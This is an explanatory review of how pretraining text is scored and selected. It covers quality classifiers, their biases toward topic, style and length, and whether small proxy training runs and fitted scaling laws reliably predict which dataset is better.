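| How the text was selected | General knowledge | Commonsense reasoning | Reading comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.8 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 43.8 |
| Lowest perplexity | 52.5 | 40.5 | 26.5 | 41.5 |
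| Similarity to Wikipedia | 54.9 | 41.9 | 27.4 | 43.2 |
| Similarity to books | 52.5 | 46.9 | 28.9 | 44.5 |
| Educational value | 57.7 | 46.7 | 28.1 | 46.2 |
| Weighted combination of 25 scores | 58.9 | 45.4 | 31.6 | 47.0 |

Selecting text with low perplexity worked worse than selecting at random, although perplexity filtering had helped in *DataComp-LM*, which used a different pool and reference model. Selecting text similar to Wikipedia improved general knowledge and hurt commonsense reasoning, while selecting text similar to books did nearly the opposite. Yet the two similarity scores rank the pool almost identically. They can still select different text because a strict filter keeps only the very top of each ranking, where the two can differ.

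The weighted combination of the 25 scores did best, while a plain average of them reached only 44.7. The scores contained useful information, but Zhuang and colleagues had to train 256 tiny models on different selections of data to find out how much each score should count.

The two best-known open classifiers, from DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu, also give high scores to different websites. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset that Nvidia built from Common Crawl, listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages under each classifier. Only 368 domains were on both lists, so Nvidia combined several classifiers. *propella-1* (2026) separately rated several properties of 10,000 documents from each of the five quality bands based on this combined score. Higher bands were better on average, but the "high" band still contained pure marketing, incomplete pages and pages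 with little information.

Reflection AI compared the two open classifiers with its own on three tests. Two use AUC, the probability that a good page gets a higher score than a bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The third compares each classifier's ranking of about 100 pages with a strong language model's ranking.

| Test | DataComp-LM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
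| Hand-picked difficult pages (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Ranking of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

The comparison favors Reflection AI's classifier because it learned from the same language-model judge that labeled the ordinary pages. The difficult pages were also meant to expose mistakes, such as those on well-written documents about taboo subjects. Still, the open classifiers agree poorly with a careful reader, and which of them is better depends on the test.

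Which scoring method works best also depends on the language and the subject. In *DataComp-LM*, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.9 after training on 280 billion tokens of the project's own data and 41.9 after training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu, though these datasets differ in more than the classifier. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) tried both projects' scoring methods on Chinese web text, and the FineWeb-Edu method did better on Chinese benchmarks, by 0.329 to 0.305. *DataPrep-Bench* (2026) compared quality metrics with the results of training in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Individual metrics worked in a field or two and failed in others, and some correlations reversed, so that higher scores went with worse training results. So a score that works on one dataset won't reliably work on another.

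### Which texts early classifiers scored highly

Studies of older filters help explain the disagreement. OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, with a classifier that separated Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web text. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 US high schools.

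Scores depended heavily on topic. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than articles about food, and sports articles scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. Schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher on average, but each of these effects was small. A doubling of local home values, for example, went with a rise of one point. Together, the school and neighborhood traits explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

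Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with other standards of good writing. News articles from factually reliable and unreliable outlets got similar scores. For 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, and they depended far more on the essay question than on the grade. Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction. The filter evidently measured resemblance to its reference set, which contains plenty of political news and few poems. The researchers trained no language models, so their study doesn't show whether the rejected text would have been useful.

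Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, did test the effect on training. Gao used a similar classifier to make several 40-gigabyte training sets from Common Crawl, discarding between 41% and 93% of the documents. Gao then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Average accuracy on 13 tasks first rose and then fell as the filter became stricter. The training sets were all the same size, so a shortage of text can't explain the fall. OpenAI had discarded about 98.7% for GPT-3.

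Gao suspected that the cause was Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. A very strict filter keeps the documents that superficially resemble the reference set most, and many of these may not be good. It also removes whole kinds of text. The share of book-like documents held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. The share of text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier.

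### Why a classifier doesn't copy its reference set

Developers often assume that they would train on the reference set itself if it were large enough, and that the classifier finds more text of the same kind. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, show that this is wrong. Their argument starts with the score of an ideal classifier that has seen equal numbers of reference documents and web documents:

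s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

Here p_HQ(x) is the probability of document x in the reference set (HQ stands for high quality), and p_LQ(x) is its probability in the web pool (LQ, low quality). Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_LQ(x) gives s = r/(1 + r), where r = p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). The score rises with r, so sorting documents by score is the same as sorting them by r. A document can rank high because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the web pool.

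Suppose that only three kinds of text exist, in the following proportions.

| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of web pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | 10% | 0.2% | 50 | 0.98 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Forum posts | 30% | 79.8% | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Encyclopedia articles make up most of the reference set, but exam answers get the highest score because they are so rare on the web. A filter that keeps the top 0.2% of the pool keeps only exam answers. A filter that keeps the top 20.2% also keeps the articles, which then make up 99% of the result because the filter keeps both types in the proportions they have on the web. Neither selection looks like the reference set, and a model trained on either will be bad at predicting forum posts.

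Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (3 million examples of instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (1 million documents) and the questions of ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science. For each reference set they trained a classifier, kept various fractions of the pool, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the text they kept. They never repeated any text, so repetition can't have affected the comparison.

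Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. When the reference set was mathematical web pages, however, accuracy rose and then fell under the strictest filter, probably because the selected text was too specialized. Loss on the reference set followed a different pattern. It first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter, for every reference set except ARC-Easy itself. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, some models trained on strictly filtered data predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

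This loss also measures how different the training text is from the reference set. For a model that has learned its training text perfectly, the loss on the reference set is

H(reference set) + KL(reference set ‖ training text)

The first term, the entropy, is the unpredictability of the reference set, and filtering doesn't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from learning a different distribution. A rising loss therefore means the filtered text is moving away from the reference set. Real models learn their training text imperfectly, so this is an approximation.

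To find out why accuracy improved anyway, the researchers divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss kept falling on the highest-scoring part, which was also the most similar to ARC-Easy, but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. So the classifier in effect filters the reference set too, dropping documents that look like ordinary web pages. The researchers argue that these are often the worse documents because the web contains so much noise.

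They also tried importance sampling, which selects web text in the proportions of the reference set. In the example above, the target would be 10% exam answers, 60% articles and 30% forum posts. With OpenOrca as the reference set, this gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did but worse benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, it improved both loss and accuracy. Copying a reference set works well if the set is the task the developer wants the model to do.

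One experiment used two rounds of filtering. The researchers scored the pool with OpenOrca as the reference set and kept the top 20% as a new reference set, which was large enough to train on. They then trained a second classifier on the new reference set and selected the top 1% by its scores. A model trained on the twice-filtered text reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained directly on the new reference set. Neither model ran out of text, so more text of the reference kind would not have closed the gap. But the new reference set was itself filtered web text, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web pages are better than an equally large library of carefully edited books.

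Classifiers also pick up accidental features such as length, which has no fixed relation to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave short documents higher scores. This bias persisted when the researchers removed short documents from the reference examples, and it stopped only when they matched the lengths of the web examples. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter had the opposite bias, and doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points.

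### Data-conditioning

Nait Saada and colleagues propose a different definition of quality, which they call data-conditioning. A clean dataset is better conditioned than a dirty one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data itself:

L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

L is the loss, D_dirty is the dirty dataset, and θ_clean and θ_dirty are the parameters after training on the clean and dirty datasets, with the same method and number of examples. If the inequality holds and there is enough clean text, a developer has no reason to train on the dirty text, even if they only want to predict dirty text.

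No dataset could meet this definition if training were perfect. Perfect training on the dirty data would find the parameters with the lowest possible loss on that data, so no other dataset could lead to a lower loss. Real training stops far short of that point, and a model may learn the patterns of language faster from clean text. The name comes from mathematical optimization, where a well-conditioned problem is one that standard methods solve quickly.

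The researchers first tested the idea on text whose quality they controlled, by shuffling the tokens in a chosen share of ordinary web documents to turn them into nonsense. A model trained on a set with fewer shuffled documents usually did better on a set with more of them than a model trained on that second set. The main exception was the model trained on no shuffled documents, presumably because a model that has never been trained on nonsense assigns it very low probability.

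Classifier scores didn't produce this pattern. When the researchers divided the pool into bands by score, with OpenOrca as the reference set, training on a higher band did not generally improve predictions on lower bands. Models trained on middle bands predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those extremes. The researchers suggest this may be because the middle bands are more diverse. They conclude that the scores mostly capture similarity of style and subject, and that a model trained on one style improves little on another.

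For the shuffled text, they also checked whether small models give the same answer as larger ones. They trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and fitted a separate Chinchilla law to each pairing of a training set and a test set. The fitted laws predicted that mostly the same datasets would stay better conditioned as models and training sets grew, although the advantage applied to fewer pairs as the number of training tokens increased. Small models might therefore be enough for comparing datasets. But the evidence comes from artificially damaged text, and such damage is much easier to detect than the difference between two respectable web pages.

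Data-conditioning would also be awkward to put in a scaling law. It can rank two datasets but not measure how much better one is, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. It also depends on the loss, so a dataset can be well conditioned without giving a model the abilities that developers want.

### Educational content or Wikipedia style?

Ratings by a language model don't need a reference set, and their criteria are explicit. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether the resulting scores follow those criteria. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with three classifiers that imitate ratings of educational value: the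 original FineWeb-Edu classifier and two from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that reached 3 only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | about 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | about 5% |

Rewriting raised scores by an average of only 0.3 on a five-point scale. But FineWeb-Edu contains only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so letting in another 6% of pages would change it considerably. The rewritten versions scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas examined. The score for someone's notes on a chocolate-flavored tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, although the new version contained no more information about tea. The score for a lesson on binary code, which was already written much like a textbook, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

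Some of the increase is legitimate, since the criteria reward coherent and well-organized writing. The rewriting model may also not have always followed its instructions, since the new version of the binary-code lesson ends with an extra sentence of praise. Still, the classifiers respond strongly to presentation, and anyone who wants to get a page into a training set could exploit this.

The fault lies partly in the ratings that the classifiers are trained to reproduce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages by the same criteria, three to a page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller. They did not train language models on the original and rewritten pages, and a rewritten page could be better training text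 even if it is no more educational.

The FastText classifier from *DataComp-LM* may have a similar weakness. Its reference set consists largely of questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the classifier's unusual cases and suggests that it learned to treat news articles and other text not in this format as low quality.

### Imperfect scores still improve models

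Developers can reply that a score can be useful without measuring quality exactly, and they have good evidence. When Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, using FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU and from 46% to 57% on ARC, the school-science benchmark. In *DataComp-LM*, fastText filtering raised a smaller model's average benchmark score from 27.5 to 30.2, more than any other filter tried.

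Better scores can also produce better models. Reflection AI used each classifier to sort the same English web text into bands, then repeated the higher bands more often in training, using the same schedule for every classifier. The DataComp-LM classifier would have needed 1.35 times as much compute to match the loss that Reflection AI's own classifier achieved on general web text. The classifiers ranked in the same order in training as in the tests of judgment, which take fewer resources. A score that agrees more closely with careful readers can therefore be more useful, at least among these classifiers.

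A rough score works because much of a raw crawl is bad by any standard. A classifier that confuses good essays with average ones can still recognize spam. Nait Saada and colleagues say that the main benefit of filtering is removing bad text at scale rather than finding a tiny subset of excellent text.

These results show that one filter helped on one pool, as measured by a particular set of tests. FineWeb-Edu's largest gains were on school and exam questions, as one would expect from a filter that selects school material. The model trained on it predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than the model trained on FineWeb, but predicted Reddit posts and general web pages worse. The filter also reduced the share of text on business, law, entertainment and travel. A developer who wanted a model to help with contracts or film scripts might prefer the unfiltered data. With enough compute,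 unfiltered data can sometimes give better results even on general tests.

A scaling law also requires a measure of how much a difference in score affects model performance, but the scores only rank documents. FineWeb-Edu's scale doesn't imply that going from 2 to 3 helps a model as much as going from 3 to 4, or that either step is worth a certain number of extra tokens. Some researchers have built score bands into a scaling law, but they still need training runs to estimate each band's value. Penedo and colleagues chose their cutoff of 3 by comparing trained models. Reflection AI also made training runs its main test of a classifier, because even close agreement with human judgment doesn't guarantee a better model.

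## Can small training runs show which dataset is better?

Developers who can't reliably score a dataset in advance can still test it by training on it. Training a full-size model on every candidate would cost too much, so they train small proxy models to predict how well each dataset will work for a larger model. They usually train one proxy model on each dataset, keeping the design, number of parameters and number of training tokens the same, and use the dataset with the best results for the large run. Penedo and colleagues chose FineWeb's filtering rules this way. The method relies on the datasets ranking in the same order at full size, and on the developers knowing which results to compare.

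### Which text should the models predict?

Loss is an appealing measure because it improves smoothly even in tiny models. But losses are comparable only if developers test all the models on the same text, and any text they choose favors some datasets over others.

*Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on SlimPajama, a collection with seven sources. One mixture took equal amounts from each source, while algorithms such as DoGE set the proportions of others. The table gives perplexities, where lower is better.

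| Test text | Equal proportions | Proportions set by DoGE |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 49.67 | 42.42 |
| Books | 39.61 | 35.49 |
| Wikipedia | 20.00 | 23.92 |
| GitHub (code) | 5.16 | 6.70 |
| All seven sources, weighted equally | 19.71 | 20.17 |

A developer who tests on web pages would choose DoGE's mixture, and one who tests on code would choose equal proportions. Averaging over all seven sources doesn't remove the problem, because weighting them equally is also a choice, and those weights match the proportions of the equal mixture.

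The text used to measure loss can also change which dataset seems to produce more capable models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) plots benchmark scores against loss for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, another web-based collection. On CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models seemed to do better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do better when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages. One likely reason is that models have an unusually low loss on text like their training data, which makes their benchmark scores look poor for that loss.

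The choice of test text matters less when the models being compared differ greatly in ability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied how the abilities of open-weight reasoning models grew over time at a fixed perplexity, and got similar results with code, web text and miscellaneous training text. A much stronger model usually predicts every kind of text better. Candidate datasets for the same training run are more likely to produce models with similar overall ability but different strengths, so which model scores better can depend on the test text.

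### Why benchmark scores are noisy

Benchmarks are closer to what developers want to measure, but small models do badly on them. Proxy models that can't solve any of the problems all score zero or chance level, whatever data they were trained on. Accuracy also discards information, because it counts a nearly correct answer the same as a completely wrong one.

Chance affects the scores too. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a school-science benchmark, varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of models with 1 billion parameters. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated runs on the same data had standard deviations of up to 2 points for some datasets on most benchmarks. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation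 of about 2.8 points, so a 2-point lead on one benchmark could easily be luck.

Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with a benchmark's signal, which is the gap between the best and worst models' scores. They measure noise as the standard deviation of the score over a model's last few saved versions, and divide both signal and noise by the average score. If 25 models score between 30 and 36 and each one's score varies with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio of signal to noise is about 12. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how well small models predicted the ranking of larger ones. Adding questions doesn't always help, since a selection of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects predicted rankings better than the full benchmark, by 2.6 percentage points.

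### How often do small-scale rankings hold?

*DataDecide*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the most extensive public test of the method. Magnusson and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 1,050 models, but stopped most of the repeat runs early. The datasets included C4, FineWeb-Edu and the web data from *DataComp-LM*, and versions with different filters, mixtures and deduplication. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla ratio, so the largest models were trained on 100 billion tokens. The project took about 820,000 GPU hours on Nvidia H100s.

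The researchers ranked the datasets by the average accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Then they checked how often the results from smaller models gave the same winner for a pair of datasets. They call this rate decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time. Training a model of that size takes only about 2% of the compute of the largest one, because the number of tokens grows with the number of parameters. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so about 60 pairs were ranked wrongly. Many of these mistakes may matter little, because decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal datasets the same as a wrong choice between a good one and a bad one.

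The compute needed to predict dataset rankings varied widely by benchmark. On ARC Easy, small models could predict the rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the largest models used. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only predictions clearly better than guessing came from partly trained versions of the largest models.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a separate scaling law to each dataset and choosing the one with the best predicted score at 1 billion parameters. Their main version used two equations:

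L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The first step predicts loss from compute, C. The second converts loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, whose height, steepness and position depend on the fitted constants a, b, k and L₀. In principle, fitting a separate scaling law to each dataset should work better than ranking the datasets at one size, because a single-size ranking can't predict that one dataset will overtake another. But none of the eight versions of this method made better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute. The fitted curves often crossed, although the researchers found it hard to tell true crossovers from noise.

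The 80% figure applies only to predictions about models with 1 billion parameters. The largest runs in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10^20 FLOPs, less than 1/800 of the compute DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. No comparable public experiment shows whether dataset rankings at 1 billion parameters hold for the largest models.

### Better predictions from small models

A proxy model that gets every problem wrong may still give the right answers a higher probability than another proxy model does. Heineman and colleagues therefore replaced the usual benchmark scores with bits per byte, the loss on the correct answer's text, adjusted for length. The table shows how often the dataset that scored better on this measure with 150-million-parameter models was also the better one for 1-billion-parameter models.

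| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average over 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

Part of this improvement may come from changing what the small models are used to predict. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy by applying the same measure to the small and large models, so the right-hand column shows how well small models predict the larger models' bits per byte. A developer may care more about how many problems the large model solves. In tests by Magnusson and colleagues, the probability that small models gave to correct answers predicted the larger models' accuracy on code but not on mathematics,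 where it predicted only the probability that the larger models gave to correct answers.

Reasoning is especially hard to predict from small models, because it often becomes reliable only above 7 billion parameters. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) tested small proxy models on worked solutions written by leading models, giving more weight to the parts that mattered most for the task. With this method, proxy models with at most 1 billion parameters could help predict the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion. It also ranked datasets using less than a hundredth of the compute needed by the best earlier method.

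Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested another measure on the *DataDecide* models. They gave each small proxy model a worked solution written by a much larger model and checked how often the actual next token was among the proxy's five most probable choices, giving more weight to common tokens. With models of only 4 million parameters, this measure identified the better dataset more than 85% of the time, using about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. Ordinary benchmark accuracy needed more than a tenth of the larger models' compute to do as well.

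This is a strong result, but the measure was the best of 80 that the researchers tried on the same 25 datasets, so it may do somewhat worse on new datasets. A different measure worked best for comparing finished models. The test also used the same ten multiple-choice benchmarks as *DataDecide*, and Patel, Reddy and colleagues say they haven't shown that the method can select data for reasoning.

### Training settings can change the winner

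Comparisons between datasets usually keep the training settings the same. But developers tune the settings of a large run to suit the chosen dataset, so a dataset can do worse in a small comparison only because the shared settings suited the other one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the web data from *DataComp-LM* with a more strictly deduplicated version, using models with 125 million parameters. The original data gave better results at a common learning rate, but raising the rate slightly reversed the result.

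A simplified calculation shows how the learning rate can change which of two datasets looks better. If a model takes one training step with learning rate η, its loss on the test text changes by about −aη + bη². Here a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b measures the harm from the curvature of the loss when the step is too long. Suppose that a = 10 and b = 50 for one dataset, and a = 8 and b = 10 for another. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.095 and the second by 0.079. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.5 and the second by 0.7.

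Wang, Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which makes the second term negligible. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy model at rates under 0.0001. Rankings on most benchmarks also became more reliable.

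The largest models in these tests again had only 1 billion parameters. According to the study, the ranking at a very low learning rate depends mainly on how closely each dataset resembles the test text. The main test text came from the Pile, a collection of text from many sources, and ten of the 23 datasets were variations of the Pile. The method may therefore predict loss on a given test text very well without helping a developer decide which test text to use.

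Lower learning rates might not help with repeated data either, since these experiments used every text only once. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters reached a lower loss after 36 passes over a small set of Wikipedia-based text than after 24. The order reversed at 80 million parameters, where 24 passes gave the lower loss, by 0.139.

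A dataset can also win a small contest just because models learn faster from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this acceleration, and use "advancement" for an improvement in the best performance that a model can eventually reach. A lead from acceleration shrinks as training continues. They argue that advancement is possible only if the original training text differs from the text the developer cares about in a way that better selection can correct. To detect this difference, they train one model on the unselected data and calculate, in the simplest case,

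Δ = |(target loss − training loss) − (the same difference for a reference model)|

Some text is naturally harder to predict, and the reference model, which hasn't been trained on these data, corrects for this. If the first model has a loss of 3.2 on the target text and 2.8 on its training text, and the reference model has losses of 3.0 and 2.9 on the same texts, then Δ is (3.2 − 2.8) − (3.0 − 2.9) = 0.3.

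In their experiments, with models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, gains from selection tended to last when Δ was clearly above zero and to shrink with more training when Δ was close to zero. There was almost no difference in the SlimPajama comparison, and none of the five algorithms clearly beat equal proportions on the overall average. Datasets can still differ in real ways when Δ is near zero. Δ also depends on the target text, so a dataset can have a lasting advantage for one purpose and only a temporary one for another.

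### Does a lower loss predict better benchmark scores?

A scaling law for loss would be enough to choose data if loss reliably determined what a model can do. In the best case, benchmark performance y follows the formula y = a × e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss on a test text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Plotting the logarithm of the gap between y and b against x then gives a straight line, which is easy to extrapolate.

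Lourie and colleagues examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study of language models and found such a trend in only 18 (39%). In the others, scores fell as loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to reveal a pattern, or showed no trend.

The 39% comes from one set of experiments and isn't an estimate for all benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared both in that study and in *DataDecide*, and the results differed for some of them. CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, had an irregular trend in the earlier study, which gave the models fewer answer choices, and a clean one in *DataDecide*. BoolQ had no visible trend in *DataDecide* because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. A missing trend can therefore result from the experiment rather than from the ability being tested.

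Lourie and colleagues tested whether loss predicts scores. Predicting scores is harder than picking the better of two datasets. If scores jump at some model size, the jump can't be predicted from a small model, but the better dataset may still lead before and after it. This is probably one reason rankings in *DataDecide* held fairly often, even though most of the trends Lourie and colleagues studied were irregular.

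Loss predicts benchmark scores less well when models differ in more than their training data. Patel, Reddy and colleagues compared 18 reasoning models from six families and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between the models' loss on FineWeb pages and their scores on six difficult benchmarks. These models had also received different kinds of further training, so the result is weak evidence about comparisons in which only the dataset changes.

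### Six years of datasets

Small training runs can also show how much datasets have improved over time. Patel and Han used seven model designs and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better datasets cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The oldest pair was GPT-2 with OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest was OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, with UltraFineWeb, a much larger web dataset filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

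Researchers compared two datasets by taking the score a model reached with the older one and finding the least compute that gave the same score with the newer one. The compute gain is the compute used with the older dataset divided by the compute needed with the newer one. At 10^19 FLOPs, the gains correspond to a yearly factor of about 1.51 for data and 1.24 for models.

When Patel and Han compared the 2019 dataset and model design directly with the 2025 pair, they found a 1.57-fold gain per year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate six-year gains would give about 44-fold, so the two figures can't simply be combined. Even so, adding separate effects for the dataset and the model design accounted for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Patel and Han trained each combination only once, though they used at least three runs for each point on the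 curves behind the main figures.

The choice of benchmarks probably affects the result a lot. All ten are fairly easy tests in English, and most are multiple choice. The Pile, which includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile's material does little to raise scores on such tests, and that a benchmark of programming or difficult problem-solving might give very different results. The Pile's gain was also extrapolated beyond the measured results.

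The other large uncertainty is whether the result holds at larger scale. Patel and Han think that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from a wider range of text. Many improvements in model design are also meant to keep very large runs stable and affordable, so a small experiment shows little of their benefit. The twelvefold gain is good evidence that better data can save a lot of compute at this scale, but it can't be used as a constant in a scaling law for larger models.

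### What developers disclose about choosing data

Companies would have to run the larger experiments that could settle these questions, and their reports in 2025 and 2026 vary in how much they reveal. Reflection AI's 2026 report compares its classifier with two public ones, both in tests of judgment and in training runs. Open projects reveal more. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026), a presentation about Ai2's models, distinguishes fully open models from closed ones and from those with only downloadable weights. Researchers can trace a fully open model's behavior to its training data.

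In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed loss as a common measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's own results. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release as rare transparency from a closed lab.

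*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Better data could explain part of the faster fall, but so could larger models, better designs or more compute, and we can't separate these causes using the losses alone. A larger share of code in the training text would also lower the loss on this test, even if the models improved at nothing else.

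Even projects that publish their data mostly publish only their best results. Magnusson and colleagues point out that *DataComp-LM* released its best dataset and a model trained on it, but not the models from the experiments used to choose that dataset. They also note that it didn't compare several datasets at its largest size. A good final model shows that its dataset was good enough, but not that a rejected dataset would have been worse.

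Wang, Wu and colleagues report that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small proxy models to decide which dataset is better. These companies may therefore know more than has been published, including how often small-scale rankings fail for very large models. The claim that data quality has no good scaling law can only be checked against published work. But if the companies had a formula that predicted a dataset's value from its contents, they would have much less need for these experiments.

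## How does changing the data change the fitted law?

In *DataDecide*, fitting a separate scaling law to each dataset identified the better of two datasets no more often than comparing them at a single model size. A simple calculation partly explains why.

### Where two curves cross

Suppose a developer trains models of the same size on datasets X and Y, and both datasets have the same irreducible loss. Only the data penalties then differ. Let them be 1000/D^0.35 for X and 300/D^0.30 for Y. Y gives a lower loss at first because its coefficient is smaller, but the loss falls faster with X because its exponent is larger. Two penalties B₁/D^β₁ and B₂/D^β₂ are equal at

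D = (B₁/B₂)^(1/(β₁ − β₂))

For X and Y, this crossover is at (1000/300)^20, or about 29 billion tokens. A developer who plans to train on more than that should choose X. The table shows how the crossover moves if X's constants change slightly and Y's stay the same.

| Coefficient for X | Exponent for X | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.36 | 520 million tokens |
| 1000 | 0.35 | 29 billion tokens |
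| 1100 | 0.35 | 190 billion tokens |
| 1000 | 0.34 | 12 trillion tokens |

Lowering the exponent from 0.35 to 0.34 moves the crossover by a factor of about 400. This changes the right choice for a run of 1 trillion tokens from X to Y.

The crossover is so sensitive because the two curves are almost parallel. With the original constants, X's lead over Y peaks at about 0.012, near 630 billion tokens. If X's irreducible loss were 0.013 higher than Y's, X would never take the lead.

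In a real fit, some of these errors cancel. A developer who fits runs of 1 to 10 billion tokens and gets an exponent of 0.34 for X will also get a lower coefficient, about 804, because the curve must pass close to the measured losses. Over that range, the new curve differs from the old one by at most 0.008 in loss. It puts the crossover at 50 billion tokens, much closer to the true value than 12 trillion. Errors in the irreducible loss are harder to detect, since the losses of small runs are still far above it.

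### What QualityPajama measured

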